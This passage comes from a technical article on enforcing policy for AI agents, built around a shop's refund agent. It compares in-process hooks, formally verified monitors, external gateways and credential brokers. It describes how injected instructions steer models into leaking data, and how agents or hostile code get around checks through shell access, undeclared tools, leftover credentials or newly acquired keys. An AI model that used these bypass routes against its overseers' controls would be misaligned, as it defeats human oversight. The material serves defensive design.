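In one of McCann's examples, a 121-kilobyte module imports four functions: two to read its input, one to write its output and one to write to a log. Verification took about 50 microseconds, and the certificate was 1,347 bytes.

The proof assumes that every whitelisted function is pure, and McCann relies on people reviewing the code to confirm this. The logging function could break that assumption. If the shop's host program sent its logs to an outside monitoring company, a module could disclose a customer's details through the log without any check running. The proof, which McCann wrote by hand, also assumes that the WebAssembly runtime, the whitelist, the gate and the interpreter work correctly. This is still much less to trust than before, when the guarantee depended on about 37 modules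 with 17,000 lines of code, plus any added later.

A pure module can still make a harmful request, such as a web request with a secret in its address, and the interpreter's policy has to catch it.

### Agenra's permissions and quotas

*Agenra* starts from ordinary Python tools and puts the proofs into the check. Its policy language describes where data comes from, which operations may use it and where the results may go. In the paper's main example, an agent must send Alice the public parts of a private report exactly once. The policy labels the report confidential and the output of an approved "sanitize" tool public, and it permits only public data in emails. Alice's address must match the one returned by a designated directory lookup, and the email body must come from the sanitize tool.

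The agent refers to stored values by handles, and the monitor looks up the value each handle refers to. The agent therefore can't claim to send a public summary while supplying a private report.

The user and the application each have a list of permissions. Both lists must cover each effect, and each permission has a quota. For example, the shop could permit one refund for the lamp order. The application can also require an exact-call approval, which covers one operation with one set of arguments and works only once.

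Each decision is made by a compiled program written in Lean, a language for writing both software and proofs about it. Python sends the proposed call to this Lean core, and runs the tool only after the core has checked the call, deducted the quota and used up any approval. If the tool fails, the quota stays deducted. This prevents a double payment when the payment company's reply gets lost, but it also means that a refund that really did fail needs a new permission.

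Many of the proofs concern the Lean functions that actually run, which is closer to the software than a proof about a separate model. Each result still has conditions:

| Result | What has to be true outside the proof |
|---|---|
| Each exact-call approval releases at most one call, with the approved arguments | A trusted party issues approvals, every protected call passes through the monitor, and calls run one at a time |
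| An argument comes from the operation that the policy names | Tools declare all the data they use, and the named operation does its job |
| Private data stays out of public messages unless a trusted tool has released it | Labels are accurate, and the releasing tool removes every secret |
| A certified policy change keeps every workflow that worked before | Calls run one at a time, and outside services return the same results |
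| A complete search finds every violation up to a chosen number of steps | The supplied model includes every result that tools and reviewers could produce |

They also all trust the Python code that translates the policy and forwards the calls. Tools must have only the effects they declare. In one test, *Agenra* registered a batch-deletion tool with fewer effects than the tool actually had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

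A developer using Agenra can still write an unchecked action inside a Python tool, or in code that never calls the monitor. Agenra assumes complete mediation, and its proofs cover what happens once an action reaches the monitor. The proofs in *ETAS* (2026), an agent language whose compiler tracks effects, also assume complete mediation, along with correctly typed connections to the host.

Much of Agenra's evaluation concerns policy changes, where even widening a permission can break a task that used to work. Suppose a policy lets a task delete A and B once each, and lists the permission for B first. If someone widens that permission to cover either A or B, deleting A uses it up, and deleting B afterwards fails. The agent can also now delete A twice. In a set of 51 changes, Agenra's checker certified all 21 that preserved workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote the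 set themselves, so the result doesn't show how the checker would do on typical changes. A change that preserves workflows can still be unsafe. For example, raising the email quota to two breaks nothing but lets the agent send a second email.

In tests with live models, fixed attacks made an unguarded Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and an unguarded Hermes model in one of 20. With Agenra, neither model sent it. A handwritten guard did equally well, so these runs are no evidence that the proofs improved security. The original Agenra policy would have admitted five captured calls whose email text came from the wrong source, while the handwritten guard would have admitted none. The core had enforced the policy correctly, but the policy lacked the rule about the sanitize tool, which the researchers then added and which blocks all five calls.

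### Few agents are written in these languages

One objection is that most agents are written in Python or JavaScript, and their developers won't rewrite them in another language to benefit from a theorem about it.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reply that the agent doesn't have to be rewritten. Their system, TACIT, is an MCP server, so existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to it. The agent submits short Scala 3 programs, and only those programs have to obey the compiler's rules. The compiler records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use, and it rejects a program that uses a capability it wasn't given. It also forbids features, such as reflection, that would let code evade this tracking.

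For example, TACIT can wrap a secret file so that only pure functions can process its contents. A program that would write the secret to another file doesn't compile. Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, including prompt injections and direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

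Writing Scala didn't make the agents noticeably worse. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 software-repair tasks, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it, a difference of five tasks. Developers do have to write the Scala interface to their tools. The reusable part is about 1,000 lines, and each of the customer-service interfaces took a few hundred more.

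Other designers give similar answers. McCann restricts the compiled file, so the source language can be anything that compiles to WebAssembly, but the measured modules were compiled from Rust. Mashin's existing modules are written in Elixir, which has no suitable compiler yet. *LACUNA* (2026), which also checks generated Scala before running it, could be adapted to any language that tracks effects or capabilities in its types and can recompile code while running. Ordinary Python doesn't meet these requirements. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a Haskell system in which the model's code must pass the type checker together with the developer's surrounding code.

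These replies answer much of the objection, because developers have most reason to distrust the code that a model generates. But the protection applies only to actions that go through the restricted language. If a developer connects TACIT to a coding agent and leaves the agent's own shell tool on, the agent can act through the shell instead. Scala programs that start outside commands have the same problem on a smaller scale. TACIT can limit which commands they start, but the compiler can't control what those commands do, so Odersky and colleagues recommend running them in a sandbox as well.

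## How much of the guarantee depends on trusting the runtime?

The proofs about Mashin hold only if the Erlang virtual machine runs the code correctly, and Agenra's hold only if Python does. Every proof of mediation has this form. Let *M* be the claim that the check runs before every covered effect, and let *H₁* to *Hₙ* be the assumptions that each component underneath behaves as documented. The most that anyone can prove is:

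> H₁ and H₂ and … and Hₙ ⇒ M.

If the runtime executes this code as written, the check runs. If one of the assumptions is false, the proof is still valid but gives no reason to believe *M*. Tests are conditional in the same way, because a laboratory result applies to the shop only if the shop's runtime behaves like the laboratory's.

Even a theorem named "non-bypassability" can leave most of this question open. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run shell commands. The monitor runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds its network traffic at a proxy. It translates these records into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload". A policy program written in Lean then allows or denies the actions. The monitor keeps the file changes and releases the traffic only if the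 policy allows the actions.

Tether's non-bypassability theorem states that if one policy requires another, and the required policy denies an action, no other rule can allow it. The theorem covers only how rules combine, so it would hold even if half of the agent's actions never reached the monitor. Whether they reach it depends on the translation step, which Sistla and colleagues tested on randomly generated data flows but did not prove correct. They also trust the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the disposable file layer, the proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every in-scope attack and wrongly flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless sessions. Sessions in which the agent acted through something Tether can't trace, such as a database or a background service, were out of scope.

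### What the refund agent has to trust

Suppose the shop's hook, refund tool and framework all run in one Python process on a rented virtual machine. The claim that no refund above 100 dollars goes out without approval then depends on at least these components:

| Component | What the claim assumes | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy file | It contains the 100-dollar rule, and only authorized staff can change it | Somebody raises the limit to 10,000 |
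| Check and approval records | The check reads the right order, and the approvals are genuine | A false approval releases a refund |
| Tools in the process | They use the payment key only for calls that the check allowed | A tool pays a customer directly |
| Framework | It calls the hook before every refund and obeys the answer | An update adds a route without a hook |
| Other packages | They leave the check, the key and the framework alone | A package replaces the check |
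| Python interpreter | It executes the code as written | The check's comparison gives the wrong result |
| Operating system | It keeps other programs out of the process's memory and files | Another program reads the payment key |
| Hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a shared computer | It does the same for the whole virtual machine | The host's software alters the agent's memory |
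| Person who deploys the agent | They install the hook, load the policy and run the reviewed version | The agent runs with no rules |

The processor and its firmware sit below all of these. The shop probably wrote only the code in the first three rows, and the packages alone may come from hundreds of people. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the agent loads 200 packages and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of shipping a malicious release in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

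The guarantee also depends on the person who deploys the agent, which is easy to overlook. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit adds policy checks to agents built on several frameworks, and it refuses an action if evaluating the policy causes an error. But according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, if a developer forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action while its dashboard shows the agent as "governed". The *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that registering a tool under an unexpected name bypasses rules written for the usual name. A strict mode, which refuses anything that no rule allows, closes both gaps.

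The model is not on the list, because a mediation claim has to hold whatever the model proposes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the model's weights and system prompt as trusted, which makes sense for harms that no check covers. A model also has to be trusted if it makes the authorization decision. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, uses language models to filter incoming content and validate actions. Its trusted computing base includes those models, kernel code, three adapters and cryptographic software, and its designers acknowledge that this is large. By Anderson's standard this is a serious weakness, because nobody can completely analyse a trusted base like that.

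### Six adversaries

How much these assumptions matter depends on who might try to break them.

| Adversary | What it controls | Example in the shop | Does an in-process hook withstand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered model | The model's output, through instructions injected into messages or documents | It requests a 240-dollar refund without approval | Yes, if the model can act only through checked tools |
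| Hostile tool code | Faulty or malicious code in the agent's process | A package pays with the key or replaces the check | No |
| System intruder | The agent's operating system | Somebody with administrator rights rewrites the agent's memory | No |
| Host operator | The machine and hypervisor on which the agent's system runs | A cloud company's employee copies the payment key | No |
| Dishonest developer | The agent's code and the public description of it | The shop advertises the 100-dollar rule and never installs the hook | No |
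| Physical attacker | The hardware itself | Somebody in the data centre taps the memory | No |

The system intruder, the host operator and the physical attacker all act from beneath the Python interpreter. They can change what the check's code does or take the payment key and use it elsewhere, and nothing written in Python can stop them. The dishonest developer doesn't need to attack anything, because a customer outside the shop can't tell whether an advertised hook is actually installed. Hardware attestation tries to address this problem.

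### Why code in the same process defeats the hook

Hostile tool code can bypass the check without any of these powers over the machine, because it runs in the agent's process and can usually reach both the check and the payment key. If a malicious package replaced the check with a function that always returns "allow", the framework would keep calling the hook and logging decisions as normal. Faulty code can cause similar damage by accident, for example by overwriting a setting that the check reads.

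Language runtimes generally offer no guarantee against this. Node.js, a JavaScript runtime, can restrict a process's access to files and other resources. Its documentation compares the feature to a seat belt for trusted code and doesn't guarantee protection against malicious code, because Node.js "trusts any code it is asked to run". Microsoft says the Python interpreter is the enforcement boundary for its toolkit, as it is for LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

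For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container with the policy checks inside. The container protects the rest of the machine from a bad tool, but the tool can still tamper with the checks because they are in the same container.

Developers need to vet third-party tools before loading them, because a tool can have a harmless description and still contain unsafe code. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran, 2026) describes a vetting system and tests it on 16 tools, eight of them malicious variants of real open-source ones. But if a bad tool passes the vetting and runs in the agent's process, developers can no longer rely on the hook to stop it.

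### A benchmark that assumes well-behaved tools

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) measures how well a check can do when the surrounding code is trustworthy. It defines eight invariants for runtimes built around the Model Context Protocol. For example, a tool's description can't grant authority, an approval can't make up for a missing permission, the check must examine the resource the tool will actually use, and a single-use approval works only once.

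Liu implemented all eight in HCP, a single program that manages permissions, data and tasks, and again in a separately written gateway and service with an access list. A script then ran the same 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows on both implementations and on weaker configurations. The script used no model, so it attempted every attack every time.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
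|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Ordinary connection controls, approval prompts accepted | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| Same controls, high-risk prompts declined | 3 of 18, with one more inconclusive | 14 of 25 |
| HCP | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Gateway with access list | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

Liu also made 16 altered copies of HCP, each with one check removed. Six attacks succeeded without the check that matches a call to a permission. Seven of the removals let no attack through. One of these removed only the logging, but separate, targeted tests showed that the other six missing checks mattered. Blocking all 18 attacks therefore doesn't show that every check is present.

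The checks were also tested with live models, which behave less predictably. On 24 simulated office, banking and travel tasks, hidden instructions led a DeepSeek model to achieve four of the attacker's goals when nothing checked its calls. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls the model made in the gateway runs, and HCP blocked all three in the HCP runs. A GPT model never attempted an attacker's goal, so its runs provide no evidence about blocking. In a follow-up attack study, three other models never attempted the attacker's goal, even when nothing checked their calls. The checks also interfered with some legitimate work. On attack-free versions of the tasks, these three models succeeded in 68 of 69 sessions without checks, 60 of 68 under the gateway and 59 of 67 under HCP.

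On real tool servers, both systems stopped the agent from writing to files it had no permission to change. But in their basic form, both let the agent send a secret to a permitted destination by passing the secret as an ordinary argument. Stricter versions prevented this in some cases, but every version released a secret if its label was missing or wrong. The trusted computing base therefore also includes whoever labels the data.

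None of these results covers hostile tool code. HCP passes a runtime object to each adapter, the code that connects HCP to a tool. Liu states that a malicious adapter in the same process could therefore call internal functions or alter shared state, and that HCP does not sandbox adapters. Liu refuses to call such an adapter "partially trusted" because the phrase would obscure how much enforcement depends on the adapter.

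HCP and the gateway made the same decisions, so Liu concludes that security comes from enforcing the invariants rather than from putting the checks in one central program. The evidence supports this for a steered model but can't support it for a malicious adapter, because the damage such an adapter can do depends on whether it shares memory with the check.

### Complete mediation as an assumption

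Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, make the dependence on deployment explicit in a specification called EBL-Core. In the shop, it would handle the lamp refund like this:

1. The agent's request becomes a complete proposal that fixes the order, the amount and the recipient.
2. An adjudicator compares the proposal with the policies and the evidence, such as the manager's approval, and records its decision.
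3. If the decision is "allow", a separate component issues a grant that works once and only for this refund.
4. Just before payment, the system checks that the policies and evidence haven't changed and the grant hasn't expired. It then uses up the grant and makes the payment as one indivisible step.

This design deals with changed amounts, stale approvals and repeated payments. Wu and colleagues built a small version and ran 100 trials. In each trial, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded.

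The paper also gives a proposition that comes close to the formal statement of non-bypassability. Under this proposition, every protected effect through the declared interface has an "allow" decision for that exact action and uses up a grant. One premise is that every such effect requires a grant. According to the proof sketch, the conclusion fails without complete mediation, because an effect could then take another path, such as the shop's nightly refund script.

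EBL-Core relies on whoever deploys it to provide complete mediation, exclusive control of the authority needed for the effect, protection against stolen credentials, and faithful execution of the approved action. Wu and colleagues explicitly do not claim global non-bypassability. Exclusive control is the most useful of these requirements for the shop because the shop can arrange it. If only the component that checks grants can use the payment key, the nightly script can't pay anyone.

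Other designs from 2026 rely on similar assumptions. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026), a model for chains of agents that delegate to one another, excludes direct access to tools from its guarantees. *AgentKernel* requires its adapters to be the only routes to models, tools and storage. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) puts its check in a separate proxy but still excludes supply-chain attacks and paths that avoid the proxy, so an external check reduces the number of assumptions but does not eliminate them.

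### Why reading the source code is not enough

A careful team might read the source code of the framework, the packages and the interpreter so that it doesn't have to trust them. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explains in three stages why reading the source isn't enough.

A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and the copy can include any amount of extra material.

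The second concerns compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an existing compiler has to translate each new version. Suppose a programmer wants to add a symbol for the vertical tab character. The old compiler doesn't recognise the symbol, so the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, in the source. After compiling that version, the programmer can remove the number. The compiled program still contains the number and will pass it on to every later version, even though it no longer appears in any source code.

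In the third stage, Thompson changes the compiler so that it inserts a secret password into the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so Thompson adds a second change that reinserts both changes whenever the compiler compiles itself. After compiling this version once, Thompson can restore the original source. From then on, compiling clean source for the compiler and the login program still produces a login program that accepts the secret password.

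Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The standard Python interpreter is also written mostly in C, so a reviewer could read every line of the shop's check, its framework and the interpreter, and still depend on the compiler that built the interpreter. If the reviewer examined the compiled program instead, they would depend on the software that displays it. Thompson adds that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could hide the same trick, and that it becomes harder to detect at each lower level.

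An annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a countermeasure from a later PhD dissertation, now known as diverse double-compiling. The reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the two match exactly, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, provided that the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick. This assumption is much weaker than trusting one compiler outright, but the reviewer must still read the source and trust the hardware.

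### When the model's text is the only threat

The shop could reply that its most likely attacker is a customer who sends a cleverly worded message and has no access to its packages, interpreter or compiler. An in-process hook can be enough against that customer, and it is much better than a rule in the prompt. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports a policy violation rate of 26.67% in a test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, when instructions to the model were the only protection.

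The reply is sound if all of the following are true:

- The model can cause covered effects only through tool calls that reach the hook.
- No permitted call can change the check, the policy, the approval records or the running process.
- The tools treat the model's arguments as data and never run them as code.
- The check gets the customer's identity and the manager's approval from sources that the model can't write to.
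- The shop trusts the other code in the process and the machine underneath.
- Nobody outside the shop needs proof that the check is there.

The threat model in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) excludes any policy that lets an agent modify the policy itself or the state of the process. Without that exclusion, the monitor could approve an action that disables it.

An agent with one tool for looking up orders and another for refunds can meet all six conditions, but a coding agent with an unrestricted shell generally can't. The shell runs the model's text as programs, so a model steered by injected instructions can do much of what hostile tool code could do. Some of the agents that Li and colleagues tested could edit their own settings files.

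The refund agent can also stop meeting the conditions without anyone changing the hook. If the shop loads a package for drawing sales charts into the agent's process, the package's maintainers could issue refunds too.

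## What is gained by moving the check outside the agent's process?

The sales-chart package can issue refunds because it runs in the same process as the payment key. The shop can prevent this by moving the key and the check into a separate program and having the agent send every refund request to that program. The package can still send its own request to the payment company, but the company will refuse it because the package doesn't have the key.

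The shop can more easily prove that an external check can't be bypassed. With an in-process hook, it had to show that every path to a refund calls the check, which meant examining every package in the process. With an external check, other paths can exist as long as they can't issue a refund, so the shop can examine its network rules and keys instead of all that code.

### No route or no credential

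A request that avoids the check fails if it can't reach the service or if the service won't accept it. Let *S* be a service that can carry out a covered effect, such as the payment company. For every such service, the shop needs at least one of these conditions to hold:

The **route condition** is that requests from the agent's process, whether sent directly or through another program, can reach *S* only through the enforcement point. The **credential condition** is that *S* carries out a covered effect only if the request comes with a credential that only the enforcement point can use.

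If either the route condition or the credential condition holds, code in the agent's process can't cause a refund without going through the enforcement point. Under the route condition, a request that bypasses the enforcement point never reaches the payment company, and under the credential condition, the company refuses it. The argument doesn't depend on how the code works, so it covers the goodwill function, third-party libraries and programs that the model writes. It assumes that the enforcement point forwards a request, or uses its credential, only after an "allow" for that same request.

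Each condition leaves something open that the other covers:

| Event | If only the route condition holds | If only the credential condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| The goodwill function contacts the payment company | The connection fails | The company refuses the request |
| A package uploads the customer list to a public website | The connection fails, if the rules cover that site | The upload succeeds, because the site asks for no key |
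| Somebody copies the payment key out of the agent's process and uses it elsewhere | The refund succeeds | There is no key to copy |
| The nightly script, on another machine, issues refunds | The refunds succeed | The refunds fail until the script goes through the check |

For payments, the credential condition is therefore more useful. To prevent disclosures, the shop also needs the route condition.

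*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that developers can deploy at three levels. At the weakest level, the gateway checks only the tools that the developer has routed through it. At the second, the agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. At the strongest, the gateway is also a credential broker, which means it holds the real keys. The agent puts a named placeholder where the key would go, and the gateway substitutes the key only after authorizing the call.

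Keeping keys away from agents takes work because keys tend to accumulate. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports an audit of healthcare agents that found keys in shell start-up files, in settings files that any user could read, and in workspace folders. The remedy was a proxy beside each agent that holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't copy the keys. The proxy limits the rate, destination and size of requests, but a shop that used it would still need a check on the refund amount.

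### How SoundGate admits an effect

SoundGate, the program that Khan built to hold effects until somebody decides, runs as a separate process. A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines in Python, sends it a submission before the tool acts. The submission contains the run, a name for the effect and a flag that indicates whether a person must approve it. The name has to stay the same when the framework retries, so a developer might use the word "refund" and the order number. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

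1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this effect in this run, refuse.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The wrapper performs the effect only if the answer is "release". A hold stops that one effect, and the agent's other work continues.

These rules give SoundGate four properties, which correspond to the four clauses Khan tested the frameworks against. SoundGate records a decision before releasing any effect that needs approval, never releases a rejected effect, releases each named effect at most once per run, and releases nothing more from a cancelled run.

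Under the whole-system theorem, every execution has all four properties if every operation with a side effect performs its external action only after SoundGate releases it. This condition is called complete mediation, and Khan openly acknowledges that it is an assumption.

### Kernel rules that leave only one way out

Khan also built two ways to make Linux enforce the route condition. One is a network namespace, which gives a group of processes its own private network. Khan's namespace contains SoundGate and has no connection to the outside. The other uses eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. Khan attached four of these programs to a group of processes, covering new connections and single messages over IPv4 and IPv6. The kernel then blocks traffic to every address except SoundGate's.

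With these rules in place, a tool that lacks a wrapper fails to connect the first time someone runs it, so the mistake shows up as a broken tool instead of going unnoticed. Khan reran the tests of five Python frameworks inside the namespace. SoundGate still prevented every violation, and the kernel refused an unwrapped tool's connection.

The rules guarantee that a request goes to SoundGate, but not that the request is accurate. The wrapper runs in the agent's process and sets the approval flag, so a hostile package could submit the lamp refund as one that needs no approval, and SoundGate would release it. Khan excludes dishonest submitters from the threat model. The submission also leaves out the amount unless the developer encodes it in the effect's name, for example by including a hash of the tool's arguments. If the name contains only "refund" and an order number, an approval for 240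 dollars would also release a refund of 2,400 dollars. The formal statement of non-bypassability requires the arguments to be the same, so a developer who wants that guarantee needs to include the arguments in the name, as the hash does.

A process that can connect only to SoundGate can't contact the payment company, even after a release, so in a real deployment something on SoundGate's side of the boundary would have to send the payment. Khan's confined tests did not cover this step because their scripted agents needed no outside service.

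### What Khan verified about SoundGate

Most of the verification concerns a model of SoundGate's decision rules. Khan then compared the running program with the model.

| Method | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus, a proof tool for Rust | The model, one operation at a time | It proved the four properties |
| TLA+, a specification language, with a model checker | The model, with operations from several connections in every possible order, for up to four runs and three effect names | No violation in 74,805,201 states |
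| TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+ | The same model, with any number of runs and effects | It proved all 68 steps |
| Loom, a tool for testing concurrent Rust | The actual program, with two threads competing | No failure in three tests |
| Differential testing | The actual program and an executable copy of the model, on the same random operations | No difference in 12 million operations |

At the 95% confidence level, the differential result implies that fewer than one in four million operations of this kind would produce a difference. For a small case with two runs and two effect names, Khan compared the program with the model on all 14,580 possible steps and again found no difference. Khan also put five bugs into the program to see whether the tests would catch them. The exhaustive comparison caught four, and Loom caught the fifth, which appears only when a decision and a cancellation arrive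 at the same time.

The work also uncovered bugs. In an early version, an agent could resubmit an effect that SoundGate was holding, this time with the approval flag off. SoundGate released the effect but kept the original hold, so a later approval would have released it again.

Khan does not claim to have proved that the program matches the model. The Rust compiler and standard library, the network code, the operating system and the file system also remain in the trusted computing base. SoundGate accepts an approval only if it carries a code computed with a secret key, which prevents forgery but not misuse by someone who has taken over the approver's account.

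The performance overhead is small for most purposes. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations from τ-bench, SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write and refused no legitimate one. In the mode that saves each decision to disk before replying, it handled about 12,000 admissions a second with 128 clients at once, but only 124 a second with a single client. If SoundGate is down, the wrapper refuses the effect, so the shop can't issue refunds until somebody restarts it.

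### A broker that makes the change itself

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, rely on the credential condition. Their broker controls changes to cloud infrastructure, and it performs each change itself instead of telling the agent to go ahead. In their main example, an agent wants to open a port in a firewall:

1. The agent proposes to open port 443 to a range of internal addresses.
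2. A separate admission service compares the proposal with company policy and signs a certificate that fixes the operation, the target and the parameters.
3. The agent's software sends the request and the certificate to the broker. The broker confirms that they match, that the certificate is current and unused, that nobody has revoked it or changed the policy, and that the firewall is still in roughly the state the admission service examined.
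4. The broker obtains a temporary credential limited to this operation, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

He and Yu prove that an untrusted agent can't change the infrastructure without a valid certificate for that change. The proof that the agent can't bypass the broker takes only a few lines. The agent has no credential for making changes, and the infrastructure rejects everyone except the broker, so a direct request fails.

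Both premises depend on how administrators set up the cloud accounts. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, company-wide rules must block every identity except the broker's from making risky changes. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, the agents' accounts must have no permission to create, modify or delete protected resources. Some services can't limit a credential to one port or one amount, so a proxy controlled by the broker has to inspect the request. Without such a proxy, the broker refuses to act.

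He and Yu tested nine kinds of attacks and faults, including reused certificates and altered parameters, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker or its proxy rejected every case. These tests covered only the broker's own checks, not whether AWS or Kubernetes would reject a request that never went to the broker, which matters most for non-bypassability. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds on AWS, nearly all of it spent looking up the current state and obtaining the temporary credential.

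To adopt this design, the shop would ask the payment company for a new key, give it only to the broker and cancel every other key. The nightly refund script would then stop working until somebody rewrote it to use the broker.

### Credentials that the agent acquires later

The credential condition can hold at first and later fail, because some permitted actions create new credentials. Suppose the payment company lets its customers create additional keys through its website or API. If the agent requests a new key, and the broker approves the request and passes the reply back, the agent now has its own payment key.

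*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only computer. A check on the purchase would find nothing wrong, because the price, payment and delivery are all correct. But the computer arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

The design therefore treats acquiring a resource and using it as separate decisions. The agent proposes the purchase, and the system reserves the money and sends the order. The system quarantines whatever comes back in a vault the agent can't open. It then finds out from the provider what the resource can do, and activates it only if those powers, combined with everything the agent already has, are within the policy. Even then, the agent receives only a handle, a reference that works through the broker, and each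 protected use needs its own single-use permit. If the provider's information is missing or ambiguous, the resource stays in quarantine.

A check that considers everything the agent has also prevents it from exceeding a limit by collecting resources one at a time. For example, an agent limited to one active worker can't get around the limit by signing up for four free ones under different names. If the agent gets a refund for a credential that still works, the refund doesn't restore its allowance.

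Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties under eleven assumptions, the first of which is complete mediation. Their reference implementation accepted all 20 legitimate event sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, which started real containers, both legitimate cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start. If a provider insists on giving the raw credential to the agent, the design needs a remote gateway that keeps the resource unusable until activation. Without one, the system can't activate the resource.

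### OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents, combines both conditions. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the agent and a small program called the sandbox run inside a boundary. When the agent tries to open a connection or look up an internet address, a kernel feature called seccomp intercepts the call. The sandbox identifies the program that made the call and forwards the call to a supervisor outside the boundary. The supervisor checks the policy, adds any credential the policy allows, opens the real connection and relays the traffic.

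The sandbox makes no policy decisions and holds no service credentials, because it shares the boundary with the untrusted agent. Even if a call escaped interception, it would have no network to use, because the agent runs either in a container with networking switched off, under Docker (a common program for running containers), or in a virtual machine with no network device. The agent can't start until the supervisor has confirmed that the boundary is in place, and the sandbox freezes the agent if it loses its connection to the supervisor.

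In the shop's case, the agent's process would contain a placeholder instead of the payment key. NVIDIA's OpenShell replaces placeholders with real credentials only for services that the policy authorizes, and an administrator can revoke a credential while the agent is running.

As of May 2026, OpenShell's supervisor ran inside every sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*. Red Hat (2026) pointed out that the supervisor and its proxy then shared a kernel with the agent, so a bug that let the agent corrupt kernel memory would defeat them. The supervisor now runs in its own container or on the host. Containers on one machine normally share a kernel, so Red Hat's objection still applies to them. The objection is weaker with a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

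The protection also depends on settings. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, written before version 0.1, explains that by default OpenShell checked only a connection's destination and the program that opened it, then relayed the contents without reading them. An administrator could add rules about individual requests, but these started in "audit" mode, which logs violations without blocking them. In the terms used for hooks, such a rule is installed and invoked but not obeyed. The rules for ordinary web services also covered only a request's method and path, so the shop would need another check for the 100-dollar limit.

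### Ways around an external check

Khan's network rules don't cover effects that start on the local machine. Suppose the nightly script still has a payment key and reads its list of refunds from a shared folder. An agent with no key and no network access could add a refund to the list, and the script would pay it. Khan tested a stricter kernel profile that blocks file writes, local connections between programs and shared memory. The profile blocked all three for a test program that could otherwise use them. A more precise setting allows writes in one working folder, which helps only if no other program acts on the files there.

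Old keys are another problem. If the shop gives the broker a new payment key but forgets to cancel the old one, any copy of the old key in a log or settings file still works. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* recommends credentials that expire when the task ends and work only with a second secret, held by the software around the model. This protects the shop if a credential leaks into a log, but not if hostile code can read both secrets.

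Services often accept more than one kind of login. The payment company probably has a website where staff can issue refunds with a password, and an agent that controls a browser with a saved login could use it. The credential condition covers every login that can cause a refund, so the shop has to keep all of them away from the agent. He and Yu leave human emergency accounts out of their theorem but require that agents have no access to them.

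A gateway may also lack the information it needs to decide well. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that reads a calendar invitation containing a request to email salary information to an outside address. A gateway at the email service receives a message with a valid credential and an outside recipient. It can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted, so it must either block all outside email or let this one through. A network gateway often has even less information. As Silverlock explains, it can usually identify the destination of encrypted traffic but not the operation, unless a trusted component decrypts the traffic on the way.

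One remedy is to use two checks with different strengths. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on Kubernetes, puts a gateway in front of the tools, where the user, the tool and the arguments are all available. The design also applies some of the same rules at the Kubernetes server that receives every change. Less context is available there, but the agent can't avoid that server.

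An external gateway can also check an action against what the agent did earlier. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) records an agent's actions during a session and blocks forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an outside message. Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the success rate of data-theft attacks fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. The agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The gateway does not check whether a single permitted action is the right one.

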